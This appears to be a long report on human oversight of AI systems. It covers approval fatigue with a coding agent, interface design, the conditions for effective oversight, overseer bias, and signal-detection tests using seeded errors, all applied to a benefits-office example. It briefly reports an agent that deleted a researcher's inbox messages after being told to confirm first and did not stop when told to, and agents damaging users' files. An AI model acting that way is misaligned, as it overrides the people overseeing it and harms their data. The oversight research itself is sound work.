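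Users of Anthropic's programming agent approve 97% of these prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so this alone isn't proof of carelessness. The company got better evidence by having 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replacing one prompt per session with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

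Anthropic used these results to argue for replacing the prompts with its own automated check, so it had an interest in a low number. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own projects at risk, which may have made them less careful. Still, neither point easily explains the decline over a session, which is what one would expect from fatigue.

An independent study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), had a less discouraging result. It asked people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which, such as reading private messages, went beyond the task. Participants who approved every action individually blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task and wrongly blocked about 6% of those it required. Their session was short, the descriptions were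 in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were unwanted. A benefits official who approved actions all day and rarely encountered an error would have none of these advantages.

Yan also tested whether rules set in advance work better. Another group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions. Most of their rules (114 of 140) were "ask", which postponed the decision until a prompt appeared. When prompted, they approved 67% of the unwanted actions, compared with 40% in the group that decided on each action individually. Setting rules may have made them feel protected, though the study didn't test this. Some of this group joined in a later round without random assignment, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Participants reported high control under every design.

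#### Better prompts, and fewer of them

Some approval prompts tell users too little to judge what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent proceed without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. A command such as "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

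*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends that approval prompts describe the action plainly, use colour to show how easily it can be undone, and offer "modify" alongside "approve" and "reject". *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also says prompts should show whether an action is recoverable. It warns vendors against treating repeated approval as growing trust, when it may only reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver. For the aid agent, "Send refusal letter to the Novak family; cannot be recalled" would be more useful than "Allow this action?"

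Good wording won't help much if there are hundreds of prompts. A provider can reduce the number by confining the agent to a sandbox, a closed environment where mistakes can't affect anything outside, and asking only when an action would leave it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that this cut prompts by 84%, but adds that it works only if the sandbox is configured correctly. Users may also pay more attention when asked about a whole plan. Anthropic's users reject 39% of plans, against 3% of individual permission requests. They are evidently doing more than clicking through, though this doesn't show that they reject the right plans.

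#### Summaries and interruption

A summary of an agent's actions is supposed to let the overseer check the work after it is done. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of such displays. With a long list of steps and summaries, people missed small errors that had large effects. A new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on accuracy. More confidence without more accuracy arguably makes oversight worse. Based on interviews and other preliminary work with 12 people, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that users are often unaware of their lapses in oversight.

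In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised an agent live as it used websites with manipulative designs. Supervision made them less likely to fall for the designs in 14 of 16 tasks. But they focused on the path the agent had chosen, paid less attention to the rest of the page, and had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its actions.

Six of eight participants in an early part of *When Should Users Check?* (2025) said that being able to take control of an agent still left them unsure when to check its work. The paper recommends that the agent stop for confirmation at intermediate points. If an agent makes a mistake at step 4 of 20 and the official checks only at the end, the agent may have to redo step 4 and the 16 steps after it. If the agent stopped after every fifth step, the official could catch the mistake at step 5, provided she recognised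 it. How often the agent should stop depends on how accurate it is and how long checking and redoing steps take.

Experienced users seem to shift from approving an agent's actions to interrupting them. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that new users let its programming agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rises to over 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Interruptions also rise, from about 5% to 9% of the agent's steps. Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy, which is plausible, but the figures don't show how many harmful actions the users stopped in time.

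A stop control also has to work when the agent does not follow instructions. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. A typed instruction is only more text for the model to process, so the stop control has to cut off the agent's access to the inbox or payment system directly.

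Cutting off an agent's access during a task can leave it half done. If the aid agent has cancelled a family's old payment but not yet scheduled the new one, cutting off its access then would leave the family with no payment. The payment system should treat the two actions as one, so that a stop either lets both finish or restores the old payment.

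## What can an interface not fix?

An official may have every control described so far and still leave a wrong amount in place because she has no time to check it or no permission to change it. Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions. The table uses these conditions to sort such problems in the benefits office.

| Condition | Meaning | What the interface can supply | What depends on the office |
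|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can make a real difference to the system or its effects | Override field, stop control | Authority to change amounts, time to act |
| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the case, the risk and the remedy | Income record, alerts, explanations | Training, knowledge of family law, time to phone the mother |
| Self-control | She can choose a course of action and carry it out, which includes keeping her attention on the task | Little, perhaps reminders to take a break | Working hours, rest, variety of tasks |
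| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce the risks while giving other interests their due | Little, perhaps a view of what her work achieved | Incentives, competing duties, choice of staff |

Sterz and colleagues also list sixteen factors that help or hinder oversight. Five are features of technical design, such as intervention options and understandable outputs. All five work through causal power or epistemic access, and none through self-control or fitting intentions. This suggests that an interface will help least with self-control and fitting intentions, but it doesn't prove that an interface has no effect on them, because the list is illustrative and some of the links still need empirical research.

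The screen also provides only part of the first two conditions. Suppose the official has forty files and four hours, and a flawless alert marks the fifteen files that contain errors. Each takes twenty minutes to correct because she has to phone the family. All fifteen would take five hours, so she runs out of time with three wrong amounts uncorrected and the other twenty-five files unopened. The office has to give her fewer files or another colleague, because no improvement to the alert would help her.

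The official can also lack authority in practice. If a department head routinely changes €420 back to €310, the override field is what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, because the official seems to have a choice but it makes no difference to the family.

Self-control can fail when, for example, a person oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. An overseer's intentions can also be a problem without any malice. A hiring manager's duty to invite the best candidates can conflict with the duty to prevent unfairness, and a benefits official whose bonus depends on how many files she closes faces a similar conflict. The AI Act says almost nothing about intentions, and even the deployer's duties in Article 26 don't cover overseers' motives.

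### What overseers want from the work

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) looked at whether an interface could support motivation as well as accuracy. They held four workshops, each with three people who had graded tests in psychology or computer science. Participants had 20 minutes to check a language model's grades for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer.

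Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their grades with the AI's. They found this inefficient and frustrating, and some felt bored or useless. One participant focused on answers with full marks, took points away, and felt bad about harming the students. Another in the same group looked for students who might fail because of an AI error, and had a better experience. Both were checking the same AI, so the difference probably came from how each understood the job.

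In a second session the groups designed interfaces on paper. Two of them left out the accept and reject buttons for individual tests, because participants wanted the screen to make clear that they were there to oversee the AI, not to regrade everything. This fits poorly with AESIA's preference for approval in advance, which requires a decision on every case. Participants also asked for filters, confidence levels that showed where their oversight was most needed, and ways to share odd answers with colleagues.

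Faas and colleagues combined these wishes with an existing model from work psychology, which describes good work by five characteristics:

- **Stimulating:** the work uses varied skills and has a purpose that the overseer can see.
- **Mastery:** she understands the AI and her own role, and gets feedback on how she is doing.
- **Autonomous:** she has some choice over when and how she checks.
- **Relational:** she has contact with colleagues and with the people her decisions affect.
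- **Tolerable:** the workload is manageable, and her role doesn't conflict with the AI's.

The workshops show what twelve people wanted after a short exercise, which may differ from what would help them catch errors. Some of their wishes could weaken oversight. Participants in the two computer science groups considered checking whatever was easiest or, in one group, most fun. The two psychology groups wanted an AI with a human-like or playful character. Faas and colleagues warn that a human-like AI may increase bias.

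### Eight tutors over three months

Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) tested some of these ideas in a later field study, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*. They followed eight tutors on a university statistics course where 159 students used an AI learning assistant for exercises. Each tutor had to review at least five anonymised conversations a week and write feedback on how the assistant should have behaved. The researchers attended twelve weekly meetings, ran workshops after six and twelve weeks, and collected four questionnaires.

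The workload was manageable, but by the first workshop the tutors found the task repetitive and couldn't tell whether their feedback had any effect. One tutor called it "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", because tutors take the job to help students rather than to review an AI.

In week 9 the researchers gave the tutors a new interface with five additions:

- a filter for choosing conversations, for example by length
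- a list of conversations to return to later
- an inbox with comments on the tutors' own feedback
- a page for sharing conversations with other tutors
- a way to send messages to students.

They also used the tutors' earlier feedback to rewrite the assistant's instructions once, so that its explanations would be shorter and its hints would reveal less of the answer.

Seven of the eight tutors valued the filter. The sharing page gave them a sense of community, although they had already been sharing conversations through private channels. Ratings of mastery rose for seven tutors and stayed the same for one. But seven of the eight rated the task as equally or less relational than before. Faas and colleagues suspect that the sharing page made them notice how little contact the task gave them with students.

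At the final workshop, all eight tutors were still unsure what effect they had. The lecturer wanted to assess their feedback before exposing students to changes based on it, so the feedback changed the assistant only once all semester. An interface that thanked each tutor for improving the assistant could have hidden this, and their ratings might well have risen. Faas and colleagues conclude that the tutors lacked a sense of impact because of the oversight arrangement, not the interface. In the benefits office, a screen could truthfully show an official what her reports about bad proposals achieved only if those reports reached someone who can change the software.

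The tutors also lacked a shared standard. One noticed that they had treated the same behaviour as a problem in one conversation and as the opposite in another. An interface can display such inconsistent judgements, but someone responsible for the assistant has to decide which standard applies. This is less of a problem when calculating family aid, because the law usually sets a correct amount, but officials may still disagree about what makes an application suspicious when they review fraud flags.

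The study covered only eight people on one course, who used the new interface for only about three weeks at a busy time of the semester. The researchers did not measure how many errors the tutors caught with either version. The filter may even have reduced that number, since it let tutors pick the conversations they found most stimulating, which may not have been the ones with the most errors. The study is therefore good evidence about how oversight feels over time but very weak evidence about how well it works. Its length still matters, because the tutors mentioned the task less and less in their meetings over the semester, and an hour-long experiment could not have detected that.

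### Overseers bring their own biases

An alert and well-motivated overseer can still decide unfairly. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals in hiring and lending would correct a discriminatory AI (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany add up numbers and play a game about repaying money, then used the results to build AI tools that predicted how an applicant would perform.

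Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals from the two countries each chose between two applicants, twelve times. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. The researchers divided them into three groups:

- 460 decided without AI.
- 474 had a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality.
- 477 had a "generic" AI, which used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

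Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians.

The generic AI's bias was easy to see. Participants knew from the instructions that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate, and the screen graded each characteristic separately, for example with two plus signs beside "Male" and two minus signs beside "Female". Few real products would explain a bias this plainly, yet the bias still affected participants' decisions.

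The participants also often went against the AI's advice. Even when it rated one applicant two grades higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias. An interface designed only against automation bias would therefore have missed much of the problem. People can reject most of an AI's advice and still be influenced enough by it to change who gets the job.

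The participants' own preferences mattered too. German and Italian professionals tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality, and people who stated a preference were more likely to act on it. This effect was equally strong with the fair AI, the generic AI and no AI. Gaudeul and colleagues also cite earlier research, some of it on front-line public officials, in which people relied on AI more when it confirmed what they already thought.

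However, nobody had asked the participants to prevent discrimination, and they earned more for choosing good performers. The fair AI was also somewhat less accurate than the generic one (about 85% against 91% in hiring). Overseers explicitly asked to find unfair recommendations might have done better. But real employers may create similar incentives. In interviews after the experiment, 13 of the professionals saw their role as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer advice on when to override an AI.

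The Joint Research Centre's own summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases. An interface can do this, for example by showing an official that she refuses families with a foreign-born parent more often than her colleagues do with similar files, but her manager has to decide what to do about it.

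### Oversight as an excuse

Ben Green, whose 2021 paper argued that people often override algorithms in harmful ways, also objects to oversight rules more broadly. He argues that when governments want to use algorithms that may be inaccurate or biased, they answer objections by promising that a person will check the results, usually without evidence that people can do so. The promise makes the algorithm acceptable, and if the algorithm causes harm, the agency can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes Green's description of oversight policies as "a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms" and avoid accountability.

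On this argument, a weak oversight rule can be worse than none. Suppose a town council asks how often the aid software underpays families. If the benefits office had to answer with a number, the council might refuse to buy the software. If the office can answer instead that an official checks every case, the council may stop asking, even if the official catches few of the errors.

Wilson and colleagues compare such claims to greenwashing and describe a legal incentive to make them. The GDPR gives people special protection against decisions based solely on automated processing, so an organisation can benefit from placing a person in the process, even if that person does little. The *SCHUFA* judgment on credit scores makes this harder. Wilson and colleagues find a similar incentive in the proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have excluded systems in which a person played a role. The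 Commission withdrew that proposal.

Green's argument applies less to the AI Act than to a bare promise of human review, because the provider must also meet the Act's other requirements and can't use oversight to excuse poor data or low accuracy. The weak point is that the company that sells the aid software assesses its own product. It can write "the official reviews each proposal" in its documentation unless someone asks what that review achieves.

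Green's factual premise is open to dispute. Staff at the child maltreatment hotline followed the risk score less often when it was wrong, and Sterz and colleagues cite other cases in which people found a system's errors. They warn against dismissing human oversight before anyone has defined what would make it effective. But even if people sometimes catch errors, Green's argument applies wherever an agency relies on human review without knowing whether it works.

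### Responsibility without power

The official's name is on every amount she confirms. If a family loses its home because of an underpayment, the log will record that she approved it and when, but perhaps not that she had forty files that morning. Faas and colleagues note in their field study that overseers can end up responsible for outcomes they couldn't effectively influence. Overseers may also accept this responsibility. In the grading workshops, one participant insisted that somebody had to be responsible for the grade and that it couldn't be the AI.

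Under Sterz and colleagues' definition, a person is morally responsible for preventing a harm only if she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control. An official who lacked the time or authority to correct the amount was therefore not responsible for leaving it wrong, regardless of what was logged. Several people can also share responsibility. If the official could have checked the file and chose not to, she is responsible, and so is a manager who could have prevented the problem but discouraged her from checking. Sterz and colleagues caution that legal rules may differ from this account of moral responsibility. Articles 14 and 26 impose no duties on the official personally, but her employer could still discipline her.

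Removing all personal accountability would probably not help either. Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers who feel accountable may pay closer attention. But they also point out that an official who must justify every override may let a wrong amount stand because she can't explain her doubts well enough.

An interface can make blame fairer by recording how many files the official had, which records the screen showed her, and whether a change needed a manager's approval. This would help an investigator see whether she could have prevented the error. But the office could also use the data to monitor how fast she works, which could add to the pressure that caused the problem. It would therefore need to restrict who can use the data and for what.

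### Evidence first, or no use at all

One answer to Green is to require evidence that oversight works before anyone relies on it. Sterz and colleagues report that his criticism has led to calls for this, as part of a shift from relying on individuals to oversight by institutions. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) defines effective oversight as human involvement with a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes", which is a suitable standard. To meet it, the benefits office would have to show that having an official check every case improves outcomes, and a test could find that it doesn't.

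However, a test before deployment can't show that oversight will keep working. The provider can test its screen with realistic cases, but it doesn't know how many files each office will assign or how officials will feel after six months, so the deployer would have to repeat the test with its own staff and workload. The Joint Research Centre's experiment is also a reason to compare outcomes between groups, because overseers can catch many errors and still treat one group worse than another.

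A stricter answer is to forbid uses in which oversight cannot work. The AI Act may already imply this. If Article 14(1) requires a result, as argued earlier, a provider may not sell a high-risk system that nobody can oversee effectively, however good its interface. But this implied ban depends largely on the provider's own assessment, at least for products like the aid software. Legislators could make the ban firmer by naming the forbidden uses in the law.

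The main objection is that such a ban could remove systems that do more good than harm. No doctor can approve every adjustment that an insulin pump makes overnight, yet the patient may be much safer with the pump than without it. Automatic limits on the pump can do what a person would be too slow to do. The case for a ban is strongest where the possible harm is serious, no automatic limit can contain it, and overseers fail to catch it in tests. This would apply to an office that relied on software to cut off families' main income if its officials still confirmed most of the wrong decisions when they had enough time and full authority.

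## How can one measure whether an interface helps overseers?

A provider can test whether officials catch wrong amounts by deliberately planting some in the cases they review. Suppose the provider of the aid software prepares 400 proposals, 40 of them with wrong amounts. Officials review all 400 on the screen the provider wants to test. The provider then counts how many of the 40 wrong amounts the officials rejected, and how many of the 360 correct ones.

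*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes treating this kind of task as signal detection. Psychologists first used signal detection theory to study perception, for example by asking people whether they had heard a tone or only noise. In oversight, a wrong output is the signal and a correct output is the noise. The theory separates two reasons an official might miss an error. She may be unable to tell wrong amounts from correct ones, or she may sense that something is odd but hesitate to reject the proposal.

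### Building a test with seeded errors

The company has to know the right answer to every test case. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a testing protocol with an example from organic chemistry, recommends establishing the answer independently, keeping a verified reference copy and then introducing one known change. For the aid software, two experienced officials could each calculate a family's aid from the complete file and agree on €420. The test designer then deletes the eldest child from the household record, and the software proposes €310. Because nothing else in the file has changed, the company knows that an official should notice the missing child.

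Seeded errors should resemble the software's real ones, and complaints and past corrections are good sources of examples. Officials would catch a proposal of €31,000 on almost any screen, so errors like that would make every interface look good. The designer also has to decide where the evidence of each error is. In some cases a letter on the screen might mention the child, while in others the official could find out only by phoning the family. If the evidence is on the screen in every test case, the result may not hold for errors that officials can't detect from the file.

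A rejection doesn't prove that the official found the error. She might reject €310 because she doubts the rent figure, without noticing the missing child. The test should therefore also require her to say what is wrong and what the right amount is, and the company should report all three results.

AESIA's forced-error mode could supply the incorrect proposals for the test. Alternatively, specialists could recheck a random sample of real decisions. This avoids artificial cases, but if 1% of proposals are wrong, they would have to recheck about 4,000 to find 40 errors.

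### Hits and false alarms

A test needs correct outputs as well as wrong ones. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five language models acted as overseers and checked restaurant recommendations. They rejected over 99% of the recommendations that broke one of the user's conditions. A recommendation could also come with an account of how carefully the AI had checked it. As this account grew more detailed, the share of correct recommendations that the most susceptible model rejected rose from 58% to 96%. A test with only wrong outputs would have given this model a nearly perfect score, even though it rejected almost everything when the account was most detailed. People may react differently to such accounts, but a test of officials that uses only wrong outputs can mislead in the same way.

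Suppose the aid company tests two interfaces, A and B, with 400 proposals each.

| | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals rejected, out of 40 | 28 | 32 |
| Correct proposals rejected, out of 360 | 36 | 108 |
| Hit rate (H) | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| False-alarm rate (F) | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.81 | 1.37 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.38 | −0.16 |

Overall accuracy is a poor summary of these results. Officials judged 352 of the 400 proposals correctly with A (88%) and 284 with B (71%), but an official who confirmed every proposal without reading it would be right 360 times (90%) and would catch none of the 40 incorrect ones.

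The last two rows come from signal detection theory. It assumes that every proposal raises some degree of suspicion in the official, and that she rejects the proposal if her suspicion passes a threshold. Wrong proposals look more suspicious on average, but some look fine and some correct ones look odd. On a graph, her levels of suspicion for correct and wrong proposals form two overlapping bell curves.

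Sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the two curves, so a higher value means that the official is better at telling wrong from right. The criterion shows where she sets her threshold, measured from the point midway between the curves. A positive value means that she is reluctant to reject, and a negative value that she rejects readily. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

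d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) ÷ 2

The function z takes a proportion and gives the point that has that proportion of the area under a bell curve to its left. The point is measured in standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) from the centre. Half the area lies to the left of the centre, so z(0.50) is 0. A tenth lies more than 1.28 standard deviations to the left of the centre, so z(0.10) is −1.28. Spreadsheets have this function built in.

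For interface A, z(0.70) is 0.524 and z(0.10) is −1.282:

d′ = 0.524 − (−1.282) = 1.806

c = −(0.524 − 1.282) ÷ 2 = 0.379

For interface B, z(0.80) is 0.842 and z(0.30) is −0.524, which gives a d′ of 1.366 and a c of −0.159. Officials with B catch more errors because they reject more amounts, both right and wrong, and they are worse at telling the two apart.

Stanislaw and Todorov also describe how to convert d′ into a percentage, which is easier to picture than a value like 1.81. The theory predicts that officials shown one wrong and one correct proposal side by side would pick out the wrong one about 90% of the time with A and 83% with B.

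The problems that the two measures reveal need different remedies. Stanislaw and Todorov report that quality inspectors in factories often find fewer faulty items as their shift goes on. This is usually because they become less willing to reject an item, not less able to see the fault, so remedies aimed at their eyesight or attention would fail. Similarly, a clearer income record may do little for officials who already see the problem but hesitate to act on it.

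The formulas assume that both curves are bell-shaped and equally wide. If they aren't, d′ changes when officials become more or less willing to reject. A test can check this assumption if officials rate their suspicion, say from 1 to 6, instead of only answering "accept" or "reject". In any case, the company should publish the raw counts, which don't depend on the theory.

### What each mistake costs

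Each kind of decision has its own harm or benefit. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* gives the example of a commuter who looks at the sky and decides whether to drive or cycle. Driving on a dry day is a false alarm, cycling in the rain is a miss, and most people would find one of these worse.

With interface B, overseers catch 4 more errors than with A but reject 72 more correct amounts. B is better only if missing an error is more than 18 times as bad as rejecting a correct amount (72 ÷ 4).

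Suppose a missed error costs a family €110 a month for a year, or €1,320. A false alarm costs the office €8 in staff time, because the official recalculates the aid and arrives at the same amount. A miss then costs 165 times as much as a false alarm, so B is clearly better in the test.

In real use, however, perhaps only 1% of proposals are wrong. Out of 10,000 proposals, B would catch 10 more errors than A but wrongly reject 1,980 more correct amounts. A miss would have to be 198 times as bad as a false alarm for B to be worthwhile. If a miss is 165 times as bad, A is better, even though neither the interfaces nor the harm from each kind of mistake has changed.

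This calculation gives a euro that a poor family loses the same weight as a euro from the office's budget, and many people would object to that. A family that can't pay its rent may also lose far more than €110 a month. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that overseers who correct too often may fit the purpose of human oversight better than those who correct too rarely, which is a reason to give misses a high weight. But an official who wrongly rejects an amount also harms the family if the new amount is lower. The company should state its weights before the test and keep them fixed, since a small change can reverse the ranking.

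The company may also be able to keep interface A and instruct officials to reject more readily. If d′ stayed at 1.81 and their false-alarm rate rose to B's 30%, they would catch about 36 of the 40 errors, against 32 with B. Instructions can have this effect. Stanislaw and Todorov cite research showing that a court's definition of "reasonable doubt" changes how willing jurors are to convict, but not how well they tell the guilty from the innocent. The 36 is only a prediction, so the company would have to test the new instructions too.

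How readily officials should reject an AI's advice also depends on how good they are at the task. According to the model in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), accepting more of the advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person, but can worsen them when the person is more accurate.

### What to compare the interface with

A hit rate of 70% could be excellent or poor, depending on how hard the errors are to find. The company can interpret the result by comparing it with results from other ways of doing the same work.

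The first comparison is with a plain interface, such as the office's current screen or one that shows only the file, the proposal and the buttons to accept or change it. One reason to prefer the current screen is that a company could make its product look good by comparing it with a deliberately bad one. If the plain screen also gives a d′ of 1.81, the new features haven't helped officials tell right proposals from wrong ones. Each official can use both screens, with different cases on each so that she can't reuse answers she remembers. Half should start with the new screen and half with the plain one, because people improve with practice.

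The second comparison is with people who have no AI. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) included such a group in an experiment with 290 people in Britain. Participants judged whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words. One group worked unaided. Three groups received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, either by themselves, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. The fifth group had such tools but no recommendations.

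Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. Decisions took 28.9 seconds on average with the bare recommendation and 48.5 seconds with only the tools, so a company that measured only accuracy and speed would have chosen the bare recommendation. But all three groups that received recommendations needed less evidence to report a theme than the people who worked alone. The group with only the tools did not differ significantly from the people who worked alone.

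Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias and a threat to oversight, which may be too negative. Their participants were very reluctant to report a theme at the start (a baseline criterion of 1.16), and the recommendations moved them only 0.19 to 0.34 towards the neutral point. The experiment shows that interfaces with similar accuracy can lead to different kinds of mistake. It doesn't measure how readily people reject wrong outputs, because participants were looking for a theme in a puzzle and not for an error by the AI.

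The third comparison is with the AI alone, which gets 40 of the 400 amounts wrong in the aid test. Suppose officials enter the right amount three times out of four when they reject a proposal.

| | Errors missed | Wrong amounts entered after a rejection | Wrong amounts in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Interface A | 12 | 16 | 28 |
| Interface B | 8 | 35 | 43 |

Officials using interface B catch the most errors, but they leave more wrong amounts than if nobody had checked. The company wouldn't notice this problem without comparing their results with the unchecked amounts. The EDPS warns that simply adding a person does not ensure better outcomes. Interface B could still be worth using if the errors officials catch are much more serious than the ones they introduce.

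The comparisons a company needs depend on what it claims. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding forms of effective oversight. In a handover, people take over when the AI fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, they find its wrong outputs and decide whether to override them. In synergy, people and the AI together do better than either would alone. A company that claims synergy needs to compare their joint performance with that of people alone and of the AI alone. Article 14 doesn't mention synergy, but a company would struggle to call oversight effective if it caused more harm than it prevented.

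### Automation bias, time and harm

An official who misses an error may have trusted the software too much, or the case may have been hard. To distinguish these causes, the company can give the 40 cases with seeded errors to a second group of officials who have no AI. Suppose officials who see the software's proposal accept the wrong amount in 12 of the 40 cases (30%), and those without it arrive at the same wrong amount in 2 (5%). The difference of 25 percentage points estimates automation bias. If the second group had instead made the same error and left out the child in 11 cases, the estimated bias would be very small, and the company would do better to make the household record clearer.

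*Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* reports a similar comparison, in which participants looking for cancers gave more false alarms when the computer's marks were incorrect than when there were no marks. In that task, a false alarm meant reporting a cancer that wasn't there, presumably often because the computer had suggested it, whereas in the aid test it means rejecting a correct proposal and so going against the computer. Anyone comparing studies has to check what each one counts as a signal.

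For systems that act by themselves, the test also has to measure the time from the start of the problem until the intervention takes effect. The useful figure is the share of officials who intervene in time, because the average can be misleading. Suppose the software sends a payment after 30 seconds. If five officials need 20, 20, 20, 20 and 100 seconds to stop it, the average is 36 seconds, but four of them stop it in time. If all five need 32 seconds, the average is lower, but nobody stops it in time. Officials who never react must count as failures, although they have no reaction time to record.

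The number of errors caught also doesn't measure their size. Suppose the 28 errors that officials catch with interface A are worth €20 each and the 12 they miss are worth €300 each. They have caught 70% of the errors but only 13% of the errors' total value. Gaube and colleagues define effectiveness by how far oversight reduces both the likelihood and the severity of harm, so the company should report the harm averted alongside the hit rate. Harm is fairly easy to measure for underpayments but much harder for a wrong fraud flag, which might deprive a family of several weeks' income and cause them a good deal of distress.

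### How many errors a test needs

Forty seeded errors give only a rough estimate of the hit rate. If officials catch 28 of 40 with interface A, the 95% confidence interval for the true hit rate runs from about 55% to 82%. For interface B, with which they caught 32 of 40, it runs from about 65% to 90%. If the two interfaces were equally good at revealing errors, chance alone would produce a gap of four or more in roughly one test out of three. The company therefore can't claim that officials catch more errors with B. To have an 80% chance of confirming a true difference between hit rates of 70% and 80%, it would need nearly 300 seeded errors per interface.

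The false-alarm rates are much more certain because the test contains 360 correct proposals. The intervals are about 7% to 14% for A and 25% to 35% for B, so officials almost certainly reject more correct amounts with B.

Officials who catch all 60 seeded errors in a test could still have a true miss rate of nearly 5%, because people who miss 5% of errors would catch all 60 in about one test in 20 (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05). As a rule of thumb, the highest plausible miss rate after a perfect score is 3 divided by the number of seeded errors. To show that officials miss fewer than 1% of errors, the company would need a test with about 300 seeded errors and no misses.

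These calculations treat every judgement as independent. If ten officials each judge the same 40 errors, the company has 400 judgements, but a careful official will catch most of the errors and a tired one will miss many. Even a mild correlation of 0.1 between the judgements of the same official reduces the 400 to the equivalent of about 82 independent ones:

400 ÷ (1 + 39 × 0.1) ≈ 82

Officials also tend to miss the same hard cases, so collecting many judgements on a few cases adds little information. Chen and colleagues collected 4,551 judgements on only 19 tasks, so their analysis grouped the judgements by task. Recruiting more officials and writing more cases is usually better than having the same people judge the same cases again.

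The formula for d′ can also fail in a small test, because an official who catches every error has a hit rate of 1, for which z is infinite. One common correction, which Stanislaw and Todorov describe, adds 0.5 to both the number of hits and the number of false alarms, and 1 to both the number of wrong outputs and the number of correct outputs. A score of 40 out of 40 then becomes 40.5 out of 41, or 0.988.

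### Why results may not hold in daily work

#### Errors are rarer in real use

In the test, one proposal in ten is wrong. If only one in a hundred is wrong in the office, officials will probably come to expect correct amounts and want stronger evidence before they reject one. If their ability to tell correct amounts from wrong ones stays the same but their criterion rises by one standard deviation, from 0.38 to 1.38, then with interface A they would reject only about 1% of correct amounts but catch 32% of the errors instead of 70%. The size of this shift is invented, but the example shows how officials could do well in the test and still miss most errors in the office.

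The company could run the test at the realistic error rate. If 1% of proposals contain errors, a test with 40 seeded errors needs 4,000 proposals. At five minutes each, this takes 333 hours, compared with 33 hours for the test with 400 proposals. Ten officials could do it in about a working week, and each would see around four errors. That is reasonable for a product that will decide the income of thousands of families, though perhaps not for a small company with several products. To save time, the company could use the short test to compare designs and the long one to check only the design it intends to sell.

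#### People behave differently in a test

The aid company can measure how much officials' behaviour changes when they know they are being tested. *Known Good, Known Bad* compares neutral instructions with an explicit request to audit the answer. Similarly, the company could ask half the officials to process the files as they normally would and tell the other half that some amounts are wrong. If the second group catches far more errors, the company should expect the office's results to be closer to the first group's.

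People also pay more attention to a screen when it is new, and a short session ends before they get tired or bored. Anthropic's paid testers rejected dangerous commands much less often late in a session than at the start, and a test that stopped after ten prompts would have missed most of this decline. The company should compare the first and last hour of the test, and an office could repeat the test after officials have used the screen for two months.

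#### The participants and tasks may be unusual

Neither the company's own staff nor students can stand in for benefits officials, because the staff know which errors the software makes and the students don't know family law. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who knew more about the task were better at detecting the theme, but their knowledge had no effect on their criterion, meaning how readily they said the theme was present. By analogy, recruiting only the office's best officials would probably exaggerate how well the interface lets people tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. Participants should include new and part-time staff if those staff will use the system.

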